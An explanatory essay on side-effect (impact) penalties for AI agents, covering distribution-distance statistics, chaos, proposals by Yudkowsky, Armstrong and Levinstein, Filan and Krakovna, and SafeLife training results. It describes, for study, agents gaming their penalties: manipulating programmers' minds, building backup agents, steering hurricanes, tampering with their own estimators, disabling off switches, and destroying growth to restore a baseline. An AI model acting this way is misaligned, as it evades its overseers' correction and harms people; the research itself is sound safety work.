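$\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is high when states resemble others from the same set more than states from the other set. A common kernel is the Gaussian, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\sigma=1$, $\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx0.15$ for the traffic lights.

With a Gaussian kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the distributions are the same. Other kernels can miss differences. Gretton and colleagues mention one that cannot separate two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if extreme values are more common in one. Energy distance, $D$, belongs to the same family. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the relation $D^2=2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$ for the kernel that matches the chosen distance.

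### Subtracting the floor or testing against it

Both measures are exactly zero for an idle agent if the designer knows the distributions. With a finite number of runs, an idle agent again scores slightly above zero. Rizzo and Székely's estimate averages the distances between all pairs of recorded states, including each state paired with itself. Those zero distances make the variation within each set look too small, so the estimate of $D^2$ is too high. In the normal example, with 100 runs of each kind, an idle agent would score 0.023 on average.

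Gretton and colleagues remove this bias by leaving out the self-comparisons. Their estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ averages zero for an idle agent, so it is sometimes negative. A designer should keep the negative values when averaging over many levels, since replacing them with zero would make the average positive again for an idle agent.

SafeLife's measure has no such built-in correction. A designer could subtract the average score of an idle agent, but this corrects too much when the real effect is large. Suppose an agent lowers a cell's density by 0.5 and the estimates have errors of about 0.03. The measured change is sometimes 0.47 and sometimes 0.53, but it averages 0.5, so subtracting the idle agent's score would make it too low.

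The alternative is to test whether a score is higher than chance would explain. In a permutation test, a program pools the states from both sets, randomly splits them into two new groups, and computes the distance between the groups. It repeats this many times, 999 in an example by Rizzo and Székely. If the distance between the original sets is larger than 95% of the distances from the random splits, the designer concludes that the agent probably had an effect.

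Shuffling works for independent runs but not for successive states of one run, as Rizzo and Székely warn for time series when discussing a related test. It spreads neighbouring, similar states across both groups, which makes the groups more alike than two real do-nothing windows would be. For the slower model cell, where 1,000 successive states carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, two real windows typically differ about seven times as much as the shuffled groups, so the test would often find an effect where there was none. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) shows how to set the threshold for the maximum mean discrepancy when successive samples depend on one another, as long as the dependence fades quickly enough and the two runs are independent.

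A simpler method is to measure the floor directly. The designer runs 19 separate pairs of do-nothing windows and scores each pair as if one of its windows had contained an agent. If the agent did nothing, its score has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of the 20. This works with any deviation measure, including SafeLife's, but it takes 38 extra runs for each level.

A test of this kind can show that an agent had an effect, but not how large the effect was. It will detect even a trivial effect if there are enough samples, and it can miss a serious one if there are too few. To support a claim that an agent is safe, it is more useful to test whether its effect is smaller than a tolerance the designer sets in advance. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests, in which too little data makes it harder to establish that the agent is safe.

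No test can detect every possible difference with a fixed number of samples. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easy to apply to weather. Suppose an agent replaced the weather with days drawn at random from a library of a million real days. An observer who sees 1,000 days has about a 61% chance of never seeing the same day twice, and without a repeat, the sample looks exactly like real weather.

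### Why many variables demand many samples

Estimating the earth-mover distance between whole states takes far more data than estimating SafeLife's density maps, which are averages. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), the error in an average of $n$ samples falls as $1/\sqrt n$ however many variables there are, while convergence in earth-mover distance becomes exponentially slower as variables are added. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) gives the rate as $n^{-1/d}$ for a state with $d > 2$ continuous variables.

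With ten variables, this factor is 0.50 for 1,000 samples and still 0.25 for a million. Halving the error takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many samples, while halving the error of an average takes four times as many. The floor set by the distance between two do-nothing samples shrinks just as slowly.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) uses a covering argument to explain why the distance between the recorded states and the distribution stays large when there are many variables. Suppose we draw a small ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each recorded state. The number of balls needed to cover all the possible states grows as $\epsilon^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of variables, so when $d$ is large, most of the probability lies outside the balls. That probability must be moved at least $\epsilon$ to reach a recorded state.

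Some measures avoid this slow rate. The error in the maximum mean discrepancy falls as $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the number of variables. Another option is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the states onto many lines and averages the earth-mover distances along them. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies this distance for samples from a single run of a Markov process.

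But a small error doesn't help if the agent's effect on the measure shrinks too. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports a result by Chakraborty and Zhang that, with very many variables, the ordinary energy distance detects only differences in the averages and in the total variance. Suppose a board the size of SafeLife's has 676 cells, each alive half the time. Two of them switch from always opposite to always alike, and the rest are independent. $D^2$ would be 0.59 for those two cells alone, as for the traffic lights, but it is about 0.00004 for the whole board. With 1,000 independent boards of each kind, the typical random error is about 0.001, which is 25 times the effect.

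A designer who suspects that such relationships matter can measure them directly. A SafeLife board has 2,704 pairs of neighbouring cells. A program could record how often each pair is in each combination of states, and the errors in those frequencies would fall as $1/\sqrt n$, like the errors in SafeLife's densities. The program would detect when two neighbouring cells had switched from opposite states to matching ones, but it would miss the same change in two distant cells.

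## Accidental and deliberate effects in a chaotic world

In a chaotic world, almost anything an agent does changes all later weather. A robot that carries a box across a yard disturbs the air, which changes which storms occur some weeks later. A penalty on side effects should not count these changes, but it should count a hurricane that an agent causes on purpose. Comparing single states cannot distinguish the two cases, because almost every air molecule ends up in a different place in both.

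### When every action gets the maximum penalty

Arbital's *Low impact*, a page by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a penalty that counts how many variables an agent affects. Even the twitch of a thumb slightly changes the gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy, so every act affects everything and gets the maximum penalty. The penalty could instead measure how far each atom moves from where it would have been, so that tiny disturbances get tiny penalties. But in a chaotic system these soon grow into large disturbances, and the penalty reaches its maximum again.

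If the agent is going to rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid causing a hurricane or directing lightning at a target. Yudkowsky calls this "chaotic permissiveness".

Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (2019) describes an agent that has to cool a data centre. The agent can do nothing, cool the centre normally, or start an ice age, which cools the centre more efficiently and disturbs the air molecules just as much as normal cooling. Suppose normal cooling earns 10 points and the ice age 11. With a 5-point penalty for disturbing the atmosphere, normal cooling scores 5 and the ice age 6, so the agent starts the ice age. With a 20-point penalty, both options score below zero, so the agent does nothing. Normal cooling is never the best choice, because any penalty lowers both scores by the same amount.

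That assumes doing nothing gets no penalty. If the baseline is an independent do-nothing run, an idle agent gets the full penalty too, so even an enormous penalty would not prevent the ice age.

Testing may not reveal this fault. Yudkowsky points out that an agent in training might have a simple model of the world, in which most actions don't affect most things. The penalty would then work as intended. If the agent later learned that everything it does affects everything else, the penalty would no longer differ between its options, possibly when the agent had become too capable for anyone to shut down.

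### Controlling the weather to lower the penalty

The same penalties can also give an agent a reason to keep the world close to the state expected if it had done nothing. In Yudkowsky's examples, an agent alters its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or spreads across galaxies to keep everything there close to its expected state. A less extreme agent sets up a weather-control system.

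Weather control could lower the penalty in two ways. One is to reduce the penalty for later tasks. An agent might paint cars today and get another task tomorrow, with a new do-nothing baseline for each task. Today's work disturbs the weather whatever the agent does. But if the agent also builds machinery that regulates the weather, tomorrow's work will no longer change the weather compared with doing nothing tomorrow.

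The other way is to hold the weather near its average. An agent cannot keep the weather on its exact do-nothing course past the prediction horizon, because nobody can work out that course so far ahead. But an expected-distance penalty rewards the agent just for reducing variation, as in the earlier example with a normal distribution. Penalizing the distance between distributions instead removes this incentive.

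It does not remove the incentive from later tasks. A designer could try to remove it by making the agent consider only the penalty for its present task, but Yudkowsky describes a loophole, which he credits to Armstrong. The agent could build a backup agent that would take over if it stopped working. This has little effect on the present task, because the two agents together do what one would have done alone. But on the next task, each agent can reason that the other would do the work if it did nothing, so each rates its own impact as almost zero. An agent that took later tasks into account might see the backup as a side effect, but it would also have a reason to control the weather.

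### Judging an action by what was predictable

Armstrong and Levinstein propose judging impact by what could be predicted beforehand. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice instead of Bob. That one vote makes Alice the winner. They think the breakfast should count as low impact despite its large effect, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

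The same approach distinguishes accidental hurricanes from deliberate ones. Suppose a hurricane has a 1% chance of hitting a certain city in September if an agent does nothing. If the agent disturbs the air in spring without aiming at anything, the chance is still 1%. If it steers a hurricane towards the city, the chance rises by 89 percentage points to 90%. If a hurricane hits the city after the accidental disturbance, the agent gets no penalty because the disturbance didn't change the probability, even though the hurricane might well not have happened without the agent.

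Two do-nothing runs can differ in whether it rains, so tracking something people care about, such as rain, instead of air molecules would not be enough if we still compared single outcomes.

Filan is not sure that Armstrong and Levinstein are right about the breakfast. In his version, the voter would eat apricots by default and then vote for Alice, but would prefer biscuits, after which he would vote for Bob. Filan worries that an agent allowed to decide many such close calls could have too much influence over important features of the world. In a variation suggested by Armstrong, only the AI can make the breakfast that changes the vote. Filan's instinct is that the AI should make a normal breakfast in that case, and he takes this as a reason to serve apricots in the original case too.

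The disagreement is partly about what the agent knows. If the voter is unpredictable, serving biscuits might leave Bob's chance of winning at 50%. But if the agent knows exactly how the voter will react, its choice of breakfast moves Bob's chance from 0% to 100%, which would count as a large impact under a test based on predictable changes. Predictability is a better test than Armstrong and Levinstein's other reason, that minor events could have swung the election anyway, because that reason would also excuse an agent that chose the winner on purpose.

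### Billions of summary variables

Armstrong and Levinstein must decide which worlds count as the same before they can compare probabilities. A world with the AI on can never match a world with it off atom for atom, so any exact description of a world has probability zero in at least one of the two cases.

Their solution, coarse-graining, is to describe each world by chosen summary variables and treat worlds with equal values as the same. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think it would take millions or billions of such variables to constrain a superintelligent AI. They hope the AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

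The AI only has to estimate how the probabilities of these variables depend on whether it is on, so nobody has to measure the variables themselves. The designer has to leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values. The penalty therefore has to stop the AI before it takes control.

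Let $V_w$ be the list of values that all the variables take in world $w$, and let $X$ again mean that the AI is on. One penalty they suggest is

$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w|X)-P(V_w|\neg X)\big|.$$

This is the largest change in the probability of any one complete list of values. Each possible list is called a cell.

The formula has a serious weakness. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in any of a billion cells without the AI, and equally likely to be in any of a billion different cells with it. The AI has made every formerly possible outcome impossible, but no cell's probability has changed by more than one in a billion, so $R=10^{-9}$.

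In general, $R$ can't be larger than the probability of the most likely cell, with or without the AI. Thirty independent coin tosses have about a billion possible results, and a billion yes-or-no variables have about $10^{300{,}000{,}000}$. Armstrong and Levinstein expect extra variables to make the AI's task harder, because it has to satisfy more constraints. But with this formula, extra variables can make the penalty smaller by dividing the probability among more cells.

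The hurricane example has the same problem. If the variables are whether the hurricane hits the city and the results of 30 unrelated coin tosses, steering the hurricane toward the city raises the chance of a hit from 1% to 90%, but changes the probability of each combination of outcomes by less than one in a billion. The penalty is therefore almost zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one that could work, and they say that "softer" versions might work too. One alternative is total variation, which adds up the changes over all the cells and halves the result:

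$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_{\text{cells}}\big|P(V|X)-P(V|\neg X)\big|.$$

Total variation is 1, its maximum, for the two separate sets of a billion cells and 0.89 for the steered hurricane, no matter how many coin tosses the designer includes.

But total variation can be too sensitive when there are many variables. For example, a billion independent yes-or-no variables might each have a 50% chance of being "yes" without the AI and a 50.01% chance with it. The expected number of "yes" values rises by 100,000, which is about six times its standard deviation. Total variation is then about 0.998, almost its maximum, although each variable's probability has barely changed. If the AI then deliberately caused a hurricane, its penalty would hardly increase.

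A designer could instead measure the largest change in any single variable's probability. This gives 0.0001 for the billion slight changes and 0.89 for the hurricane. But it misses changes in how variables are related, such as those from rewiring the traffic lights.

The designer also has to choose the right variables. In another of Filan's test cases, called Chaotic Hurricanes, normal cooling of the data centre shifts hurricanes to uninhabited land of little economic value. The agent could instead direct them at industrial nations, which would then emit less of the greenhouse gas that makes the centre hard to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays about the same, so a count would not reveal the attack, and the designer needs variables that record where the hurricanes strike.

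### Whose probabilities count

Different forecasters assign different probabilities to the same event, so the designer has to specify whose predictions determine the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein propose that the AI calculate $R$ from its own estimates, and they see its limited foresight as an advantage. If the AI cannot predict a chaotic event, it will assign that event similar probabilities with and without itself, which helps to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones.

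This advantage disappears if the forecaster predicts less accurately than the agent. Suppose a separate program with a crude weather model calculates the penalty. The agent knows that releasing heat over the ocean in a certain pattern will raise the chance of a hurricane from 1% to 90%. The crude model gives 1% with or without the heat, so the agent can make the hurricane likely without any penalty.

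In a deterministic world, a perfect forecaster who knows the world's exact state assigns every event a probability of either 0 or 1. An accidental disturbance can then move a hurricane's probability from 0 to 1, just as deliberate steering can.

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's other proposals comes close to this. The AI estimates how an ideal reasoner, with unlimited computing power, would judge facts about the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years ahead:

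$$R=E'\big(|P(g|X,b)-P(g|\neg X,b)|\big).$$

Here $g$ is a fact about the future, $b$ is background information, $P$ is the ideal reasoner's probability, and $E'$ is an average over what the AI considers likely. If the ideal reasoner could work out the weather exactly, both its probabilities for rain on a certain day would be 0 or 1. For a town where it rains half the time, the two probabilities would differ in about half of the cases the AI considers likely, so an accidental disturbance would give $R=0.5$. The formula would then have the same fault as expected distance.

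Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that an ideal reasoner might always be able to detect the AI. They therefore suggest measuring how much data about the future world the reasoner would need before one hypothesis, that the AI was on or that it was off, fitted the data ten times better than the other. An AI that had reshaped the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small random sample would be enough, while one that had changed little would be much harder to detect.

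The natural compromise is to use a forecaster that predicts exactly as well as the agent, so that the penalty can cover any hurricane the agent foresees well enough to steer. One objection is that ignorance would then excuse harm. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable to release poison into the environment "so long as you don't know who gets hurt".

Probabilities can handle this example as he states it if the designer chooses suitable variables. Suppose a poison gives each of a town's 10,000 residents a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Nobody can predict who will die, and each person's risk rises by only 0.1 percentage points. But at least one person will almost certainly die, so if a variable records whether the poison has killed anyone, its probability of being true rises from almost 0% to almost 100%.

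The objection is harder to answer when the agent does not know that the substance is poisonous. If it thinks there is a 10% chance, it will predict roughly a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of deaths, and the penalty will partly reflect the danger. If it has never considered the possibility, the penalty will be zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that an AI might modify the part of itself that estimates probabilities. If the penalty refers to whatever number a certain device produces, for example, the AI could alter the device. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure that any changed version of itself was equally committed.

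Krakovna discusses the same trade-off in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a thread Alex Turner started on the online forum LessWrong. She observes that people hold one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. Someone who takes a different route to work may change which people are later born, but nobody blames them for it. If designers exempt an AI from penalties for such butterfly effects, the AI may have an incentive to cause them deliberately. The easiest solution she sees is to limit how well the AI can model the effects of its actions, though this would also make it less useful.

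Limiting what the agent can perceive carries a similar risk. Krakovna notes that an agent that cannot see air molecules will treat all arrangements of the molecules as the same, much as people do. But people cannot see some poisonous gases, so an agent with only human senses might miss a change that matters to people.

Chaos limits how far one forecaster can outdo another. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as an example. No intelligence can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, though a skilled player can try to keep it away from the most chaotic parts of the board. Similarly, no agent could plan a hurricane months ahead by choosing one precise movement of a butterfly's wings.

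But an agent does not need to predict that far ahead if it can keep correcting the weather's course. AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require daily adjustments. The forecaster therefore has to evaluate the agent's whole plan. One release of heat followed by inaction might leave the chance of a hurricane at 1%, while a month of daily adjustments might raise it to 90%. A penalty calculated as if the agent will stop after each action could miss the early steps of the plan entirely. Comparing a world where the agent is on with one where it is off avoids this mistake.

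### Chaotic hurricanes and attainable utility

In the same LessWrong discussion, Filan argued that any plan that involves turning on an important computer greatly changes the world's future. Heat from the computer moves the air and changes later weather. People do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. He suspected that an impact measure could work in the real world only if it used a description of the world much like the one people use to judge which outcomes are better. Creating such a description might require as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, and a designer who had done that would no longer need an impact measure. Filan called this an impression rather than a belief.

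Turner replied by asking how this applied to attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. He had argued that the method does not depend on how the agent describes the world. On his website, TurnTrout, he also argues that impact is about what agents can achieve, not how much the world's physical state has changed. On this view, moving every air molecule does not matter if the agent can still achieve the same things.

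Krakovna did not think this answered Filan, because any reasonable description of the world, including the ones people use, distinguishes between futures with different people in them. People avoid the problem only because they cannot predict how their actions will affect which children are born. She thought a designer might solve it by separating butterfly effects from other effects and including them in the do-nothing baseline, or by measuring impact with a world model too weak to predict them. But she was not sure that an AI should escape the penalty for butterfly effects, because it might be able to produce them on purpose.

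Filan agreed, and said that the Chaotic Hurricanes case illustrated this. He was most hopeful about methods that look inside an AI system to find out whether it is deliberately trying to influence a part of the world it should leave alone. Such methods would avoid having to infer the agent's intentions from the weather. But he thought this approach might require several advances in philosophy, including a better understanding of what optimisation is.

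Turner then asked how Filan expected attainable utility preservation to work in the chaotic cases if the only other goal was for the agent to remain switched on. An accidental change in the weather would hardly affect the agent's ability to stay on, so it would bring almost no penalty. This is an advantage over counting displaced molecules.

Whether the agent would be penalised for deliberately causing hurricanes depends on how they affect it. If they crippled the countries that could switch it off, it would be more able to stay on, and the penalty would rise. But in Filan's case the hurricanes leave the data centre mostly unaffected. If they also left the agent's chances of staying on unchanged, it could devastate industrial nations without penalty.

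Filan objected that the set of other goals is itself a way of describing the world. If that set differs too much from what people care about, the agent will either be unable to do anything useful or be free to do harm. Krakovna expected randomly chosen goals to be mostly about particular arrangements of air molecules, which would make the measure useless.

She was more optimistic about a well-chosen set of goals, and expected that chaos would not be a problem for a measure that used one. If one of the goals is for vases to exist, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, even though chaos ensures that no two futures contain exactly the same arrangement of vases. She also expected that choosing good goals would probably be easier than teaching an AI all human values. She recommended trying impact measures in environments more complex than gridworlds, such as Atari games, to find out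 whether her concerns were fatal.

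## Penalties used in training and what they did in random environments

Researchers have trained agents with several impact penalties in SafeLife, whose boards are far more complex than the earlier gridworlds. None of these penalties uses SafeLife's own sampled baseline, which takes more computation and which researchers use only to score the agents after training.

### Why the sampled baseline is for testing

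An agent learns fastest if it gets feedback after every action. SafeLife's measure requires simulating 1,000 steps from the board the agent has left behind, so computing it after every action would take 5 billion simulated steps over 5 million training steps. At 5,000 simulated steps per second, that would take one processor core more than 11 days. Scoring only the end of each run would avoid most of this computation, but the agent would then have to learn which of several hundred actions had caused the damage.

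Wainwright and Eckersley think a full simulation is appropriate for scoring an agent but not for training it, though they suggest that agents might learn approximate simulations of their own. They warn that an agent trained on the benchmark's measure would learn what the benchmark tests for instead of learning to avoid side effects in general. For the same reason, they rule out any training penalty that treats green cells differently from yellow ones, so the agent has to discover for itself that green patterns are harder to restore.

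### The starting-state penalty

In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty that needs no simulation. The agent loses $\beta$ points whenever a cell changes from its starting value, whatever the cause, and gets them back if the cell returns to that value. Cells that contain the agent or its goals don't count. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

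The table gives their averages over 100 levels, each played 10 times. Side effects are fractions of the maximum possible, and a run stops after about 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't reached the exit.

| Task | $\beta$ | Task completed | Mean steps | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, static | 0 | 48% | 499 | 0.35 | – |
| | 0.5 | 48% | 569 | 0.33 | – |
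| | 1.0 | 42% | 773 | 0.21 | – |
| Removal, static | 0 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 87 | 0.21 | – |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| Building, spawners | 0 | 48% | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 39% | 999 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 996 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Removal, spawners | 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

On static boards, doing nothing leaves the board in its starting state, and the penalty reduced damage with a moderate loss in task performance. With $\beta=2$, removal agents caused only 10% of the possible green damage and still completed 53% of the task.

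With spawners, the same penalty made removal agents much more destructive. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09, about the noise floor, to 0.91. The agents were destroying the random growth to bring the board back to its starting state, the same kind of interference as taking the sushi off the conveyor belt. If the growth settled at 50 live cells that were not there at the start, the penalty with $\beta=0.5$ would be 25 points, as much as the agent earns by removing 25 red cells. The agent could avoid this penalty by clearing the new cells. Wainwright and Eckersley say that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns.

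The mean run also lengthened from 131 steps to 988, although the agents completed nearly as much of their task. In training, an agent that reaches the exit moves on to a new level, where it soon loses many points because of fresh growth, so it has a reason to stay where it is. On static boards, the same change in $\beta$ lengthened the mean run only from 69 steps to 87.

Each row seems to describe a single trained agent, so luck in training could explain the smaller differences. It probably doesn't explain the jump to 0.91, because the agent with $\beta=1$ scored 0.87. The building agents showed no such jump, and Wainwright and Eckersley don't say why. One possibility is that removal agents had already learned to delete live cells for reward. At $\beta=1.5$, agents on the two spawner tasks completed only 3% of the building and 1% of the removal.

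The penalty did no better on the navigation levels, where the agent only has to reach the exit. Agents completed 64% of runs without a penalty, 6.7% with $\beta=0.1$ and 3.4% with $\beta=0.2$. Green side effects rose from 0.62 without a penalty to 0.65 and 0.75. The task was already hard for the agents because they had no memory and easily got caught in loops, but the penalty also made their feedback very noisy. Reaching the exit earns 1 point, while every time a blinker turns, four cells change, so at $\beta=0.1$ the agent loses 0.4 points on one step and regains them on the next, whatever it does.

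In 2020, Miret and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on 100 levels the agents had not seen in training. The penalised agent did little damage on removal with spawners but failed to solve the task. Their alternative trains a second agent, rewarded only for avoiding side effects, and penalises the working agent when its choices differ from those the second agent would make. All the agents trained this way did better on that task than the one with the plain penalty.

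After training on static building levels, the second agent guided removal on boards with spawners about as well as one trained for that task. This suggests that the baseline problem could be avoided by teaching caution where doing nothing leads to a single known state, then applying that caution elsewhere. The evidence is limited because Miret and colleagues report the settings they judged best. Caution learned on static boards may also not prevent kinds of damage that occur only on changing ones.

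### What chaos does to inaction rollouts

To catch delayed harm, the stepwise inaction baseline relies on two inaction rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues summarise a rollout from state $s$ as

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^kV(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ no-ops, $V$ is some measure of how valuable a state is, and the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1 and favour the near future. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollouts' values.

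Suppose that in a chaotic environment the two futures become unrelated after 30 steps, however small the agent's action was. The share of the weight on step 30 and later is $\gamma^{30}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this is 74%, so most of the comparison is between two unrelated futures. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is 4%, but the penalty then gives little weight to delayed harm. A vase that breaks at step 50 and stays broken counts for $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, of its full value, compared with 61% when $\gamma=0.99$.

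How much chaos distorts the penalty also depends on whether values are averaged before or after they are compared. For unreachability, the cruder measure of whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts moment by moment. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they average along each rollout first. Suppose that after step 30, the value in each future is drawn independently at each step from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, chance alone produces a difference of about 0.83 when values are compared moment by moment and about 0.06 when they are averaged first.

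Averaging along a rollout helps much less if conditions persist for a long time, and not at all if a chance event permanently fixes the outcome. In either case, the designer needs many rollouts. Running 100 pairs of 300-step rollouts after each action would take 60,000 simulated steps per action, far more than SafeLife's sampled measure needs. Comparing the futures at one later step takes less computation, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it misses anything that happens afterwards.

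They avoid simulating whole rollouts by using a shortcut. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ under a no-op, then

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)V(s)+\gamma RV(I(s)),$$

so the value of each rollout follows from that of the next state. This requires a no-op to have only one possible result. In a random environment, $RV(I(s))$ would have to become an average over all the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is no harder to write, but somebody has to know or learn those probabilities.

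### Relative reachability when almost every state is new

Relative reachability starts from a score for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount for time. The score is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation measure is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

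$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

In one gridworld test, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side. The agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement after either push, so unreachability gives both the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a higher penalty because it rules out more future states, so the agent takes the longer route.

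The definition accounts for chance by using an expectation, but the method Krakovna and colleagues use to learn $R$ does not. Whenever one state follows another, the program records that the agent can make that move, and it looks for the shortest path through all the recorded moves. If a door opens on only 1% of pushes and $\gamma_r=0.99$, the true reachability of the other side is about 0.50, but after one successful push the program would estimate it at 0.99.

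A bigger problem arises in environments where states rarely repeat, which is why Wainwright and Eckersley expect reachability measures to have particular difficulty with spawners. The program treats one state as unreachable from another until it has recorded a path between them. If the actual board and the baseline board are both new, it has no recorded path from either. The only loss it can count is the loss of the baseline board itself, so the penalty is the same tiny number, $1/|S|$, whether the agent has moved one yellow cell or destroyed every green pattern.

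More experience would not solve this. Suppose a patch has 50 cells, each alive or dead with equal probability at every step. Any particular arrangement appears about once in $10^{15}$ steps, so with $\gamma_r=0.99$ its reachability is about $10^{-13}$, whatever the agent has done elsewhere. Without a discount, reachability is the probability of ever getting to a state. The exact measure would then work well, because every arrangement of the patch eventually returns, while a state with an unbroken vase might never return. But no agent could learn those probabilities by waiting for the arrangements to appear.

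Computing reachability between every pair of states also takes a lot of compute. Turner and colleagues put the number of SafeLife states in the billions, which would mean at least $10^{18}$ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. That might also help with randomness if the representative states left out the details of random regions, but the designer would again have to choose which details matter.

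### Attainable utility preservation

In attainable utility preservation (AUP), each of the agent's $N$ other goals has its own reward function, and the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward for goal $i$ that the agent could expect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted.

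$Q_i$ averages over all the ways chance could turn out before the formula subtracts one value from the other, so a no-op gets a penalty of exactly zero, however random the environment is. The agent can also learn $Q_i$ from experience, so it needs neither a simulator nor separate rollouts.

Suppose another goal earns 1 point for every step on which a certain cell is alive, and the agent cannot revive the cell. If the cell is near a spawner and behaves like the faster of the two model cells used earlier, the effect of killing it shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step. With a discount of 0.97, which the SafeLife experiments used, killing it lowers the expected total by $1/(1-0.97\times0.6)\approx2.4$ points. Killing a cell that would otherwise have lived forever lowers it by $1/(1-0.97)\approx33$ points. The penalty for the permanent damage is therefore about 14 times as large, even though nobody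 specified which cells recover.

In a related result, Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other with certainty within $k$ steps, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the totals attainable from the two states differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. For $k=10$ and $\gamma=0.97$, this is about 8.8 points, compared with a maximum of 33. But the agent can rarely be certain of reaching an exact board when there are spawners on it, so the bound is of little use for random levels. Averaging also has a drawback, because an action that makes outcomes more variable without changing the expected total for any of the chosen goals is not penalized.

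AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues found a reason to do this when they tested an agent that could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses, but not under versions that penalised any change.

### AUP in SafeLife

Earlier tests of AUP used many randomly chosen goals in tiny gridworlds. In 2020, Turner and colleagues adapted it to SafeLife with a single goal that the agent generates for itself. The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, then learns to summarise each view of the board as one number, which becomes the reward for this goal. The agent learns $Q$ for the goal over a million steps, then trains on the real task with the penalty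 for the rest of its training.

In the task of building with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward that an agent with no penalty did, caused 39% of the side effects, and had runs a third shorter. An agent with a starting-state penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

AUP's results were weaker on static boards. It reduced side effects to 28% of what they were without a penalty on easy building levels, but only to 63% on harder ones, where it also earned less reward. On easy removal levels, it prevented only a quarter of the damage. The starting-state penalty, which was useless when the board changed by itself, was competitive with AUP on static boards, where its baseline was right. It prevented more damage than AUP on the harder building levels and on removal, though it reduced reward more.

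The 111% figure is surprising because one would normally expect a penalty to reduce reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn faster by acting as a hint. If so, the gain might disappear for an agent that had already learned the task perfectly.

A more serious reason for caution about the spawner result is that Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, in sets of eight. In a separate experiment on easy static levels, the researchers increased the number of training levels, up to a new level for every run. Agents trained with AUP still did less damage than agents trained without a penalty, but the damage tended to grow with the number of levels. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with spawners.

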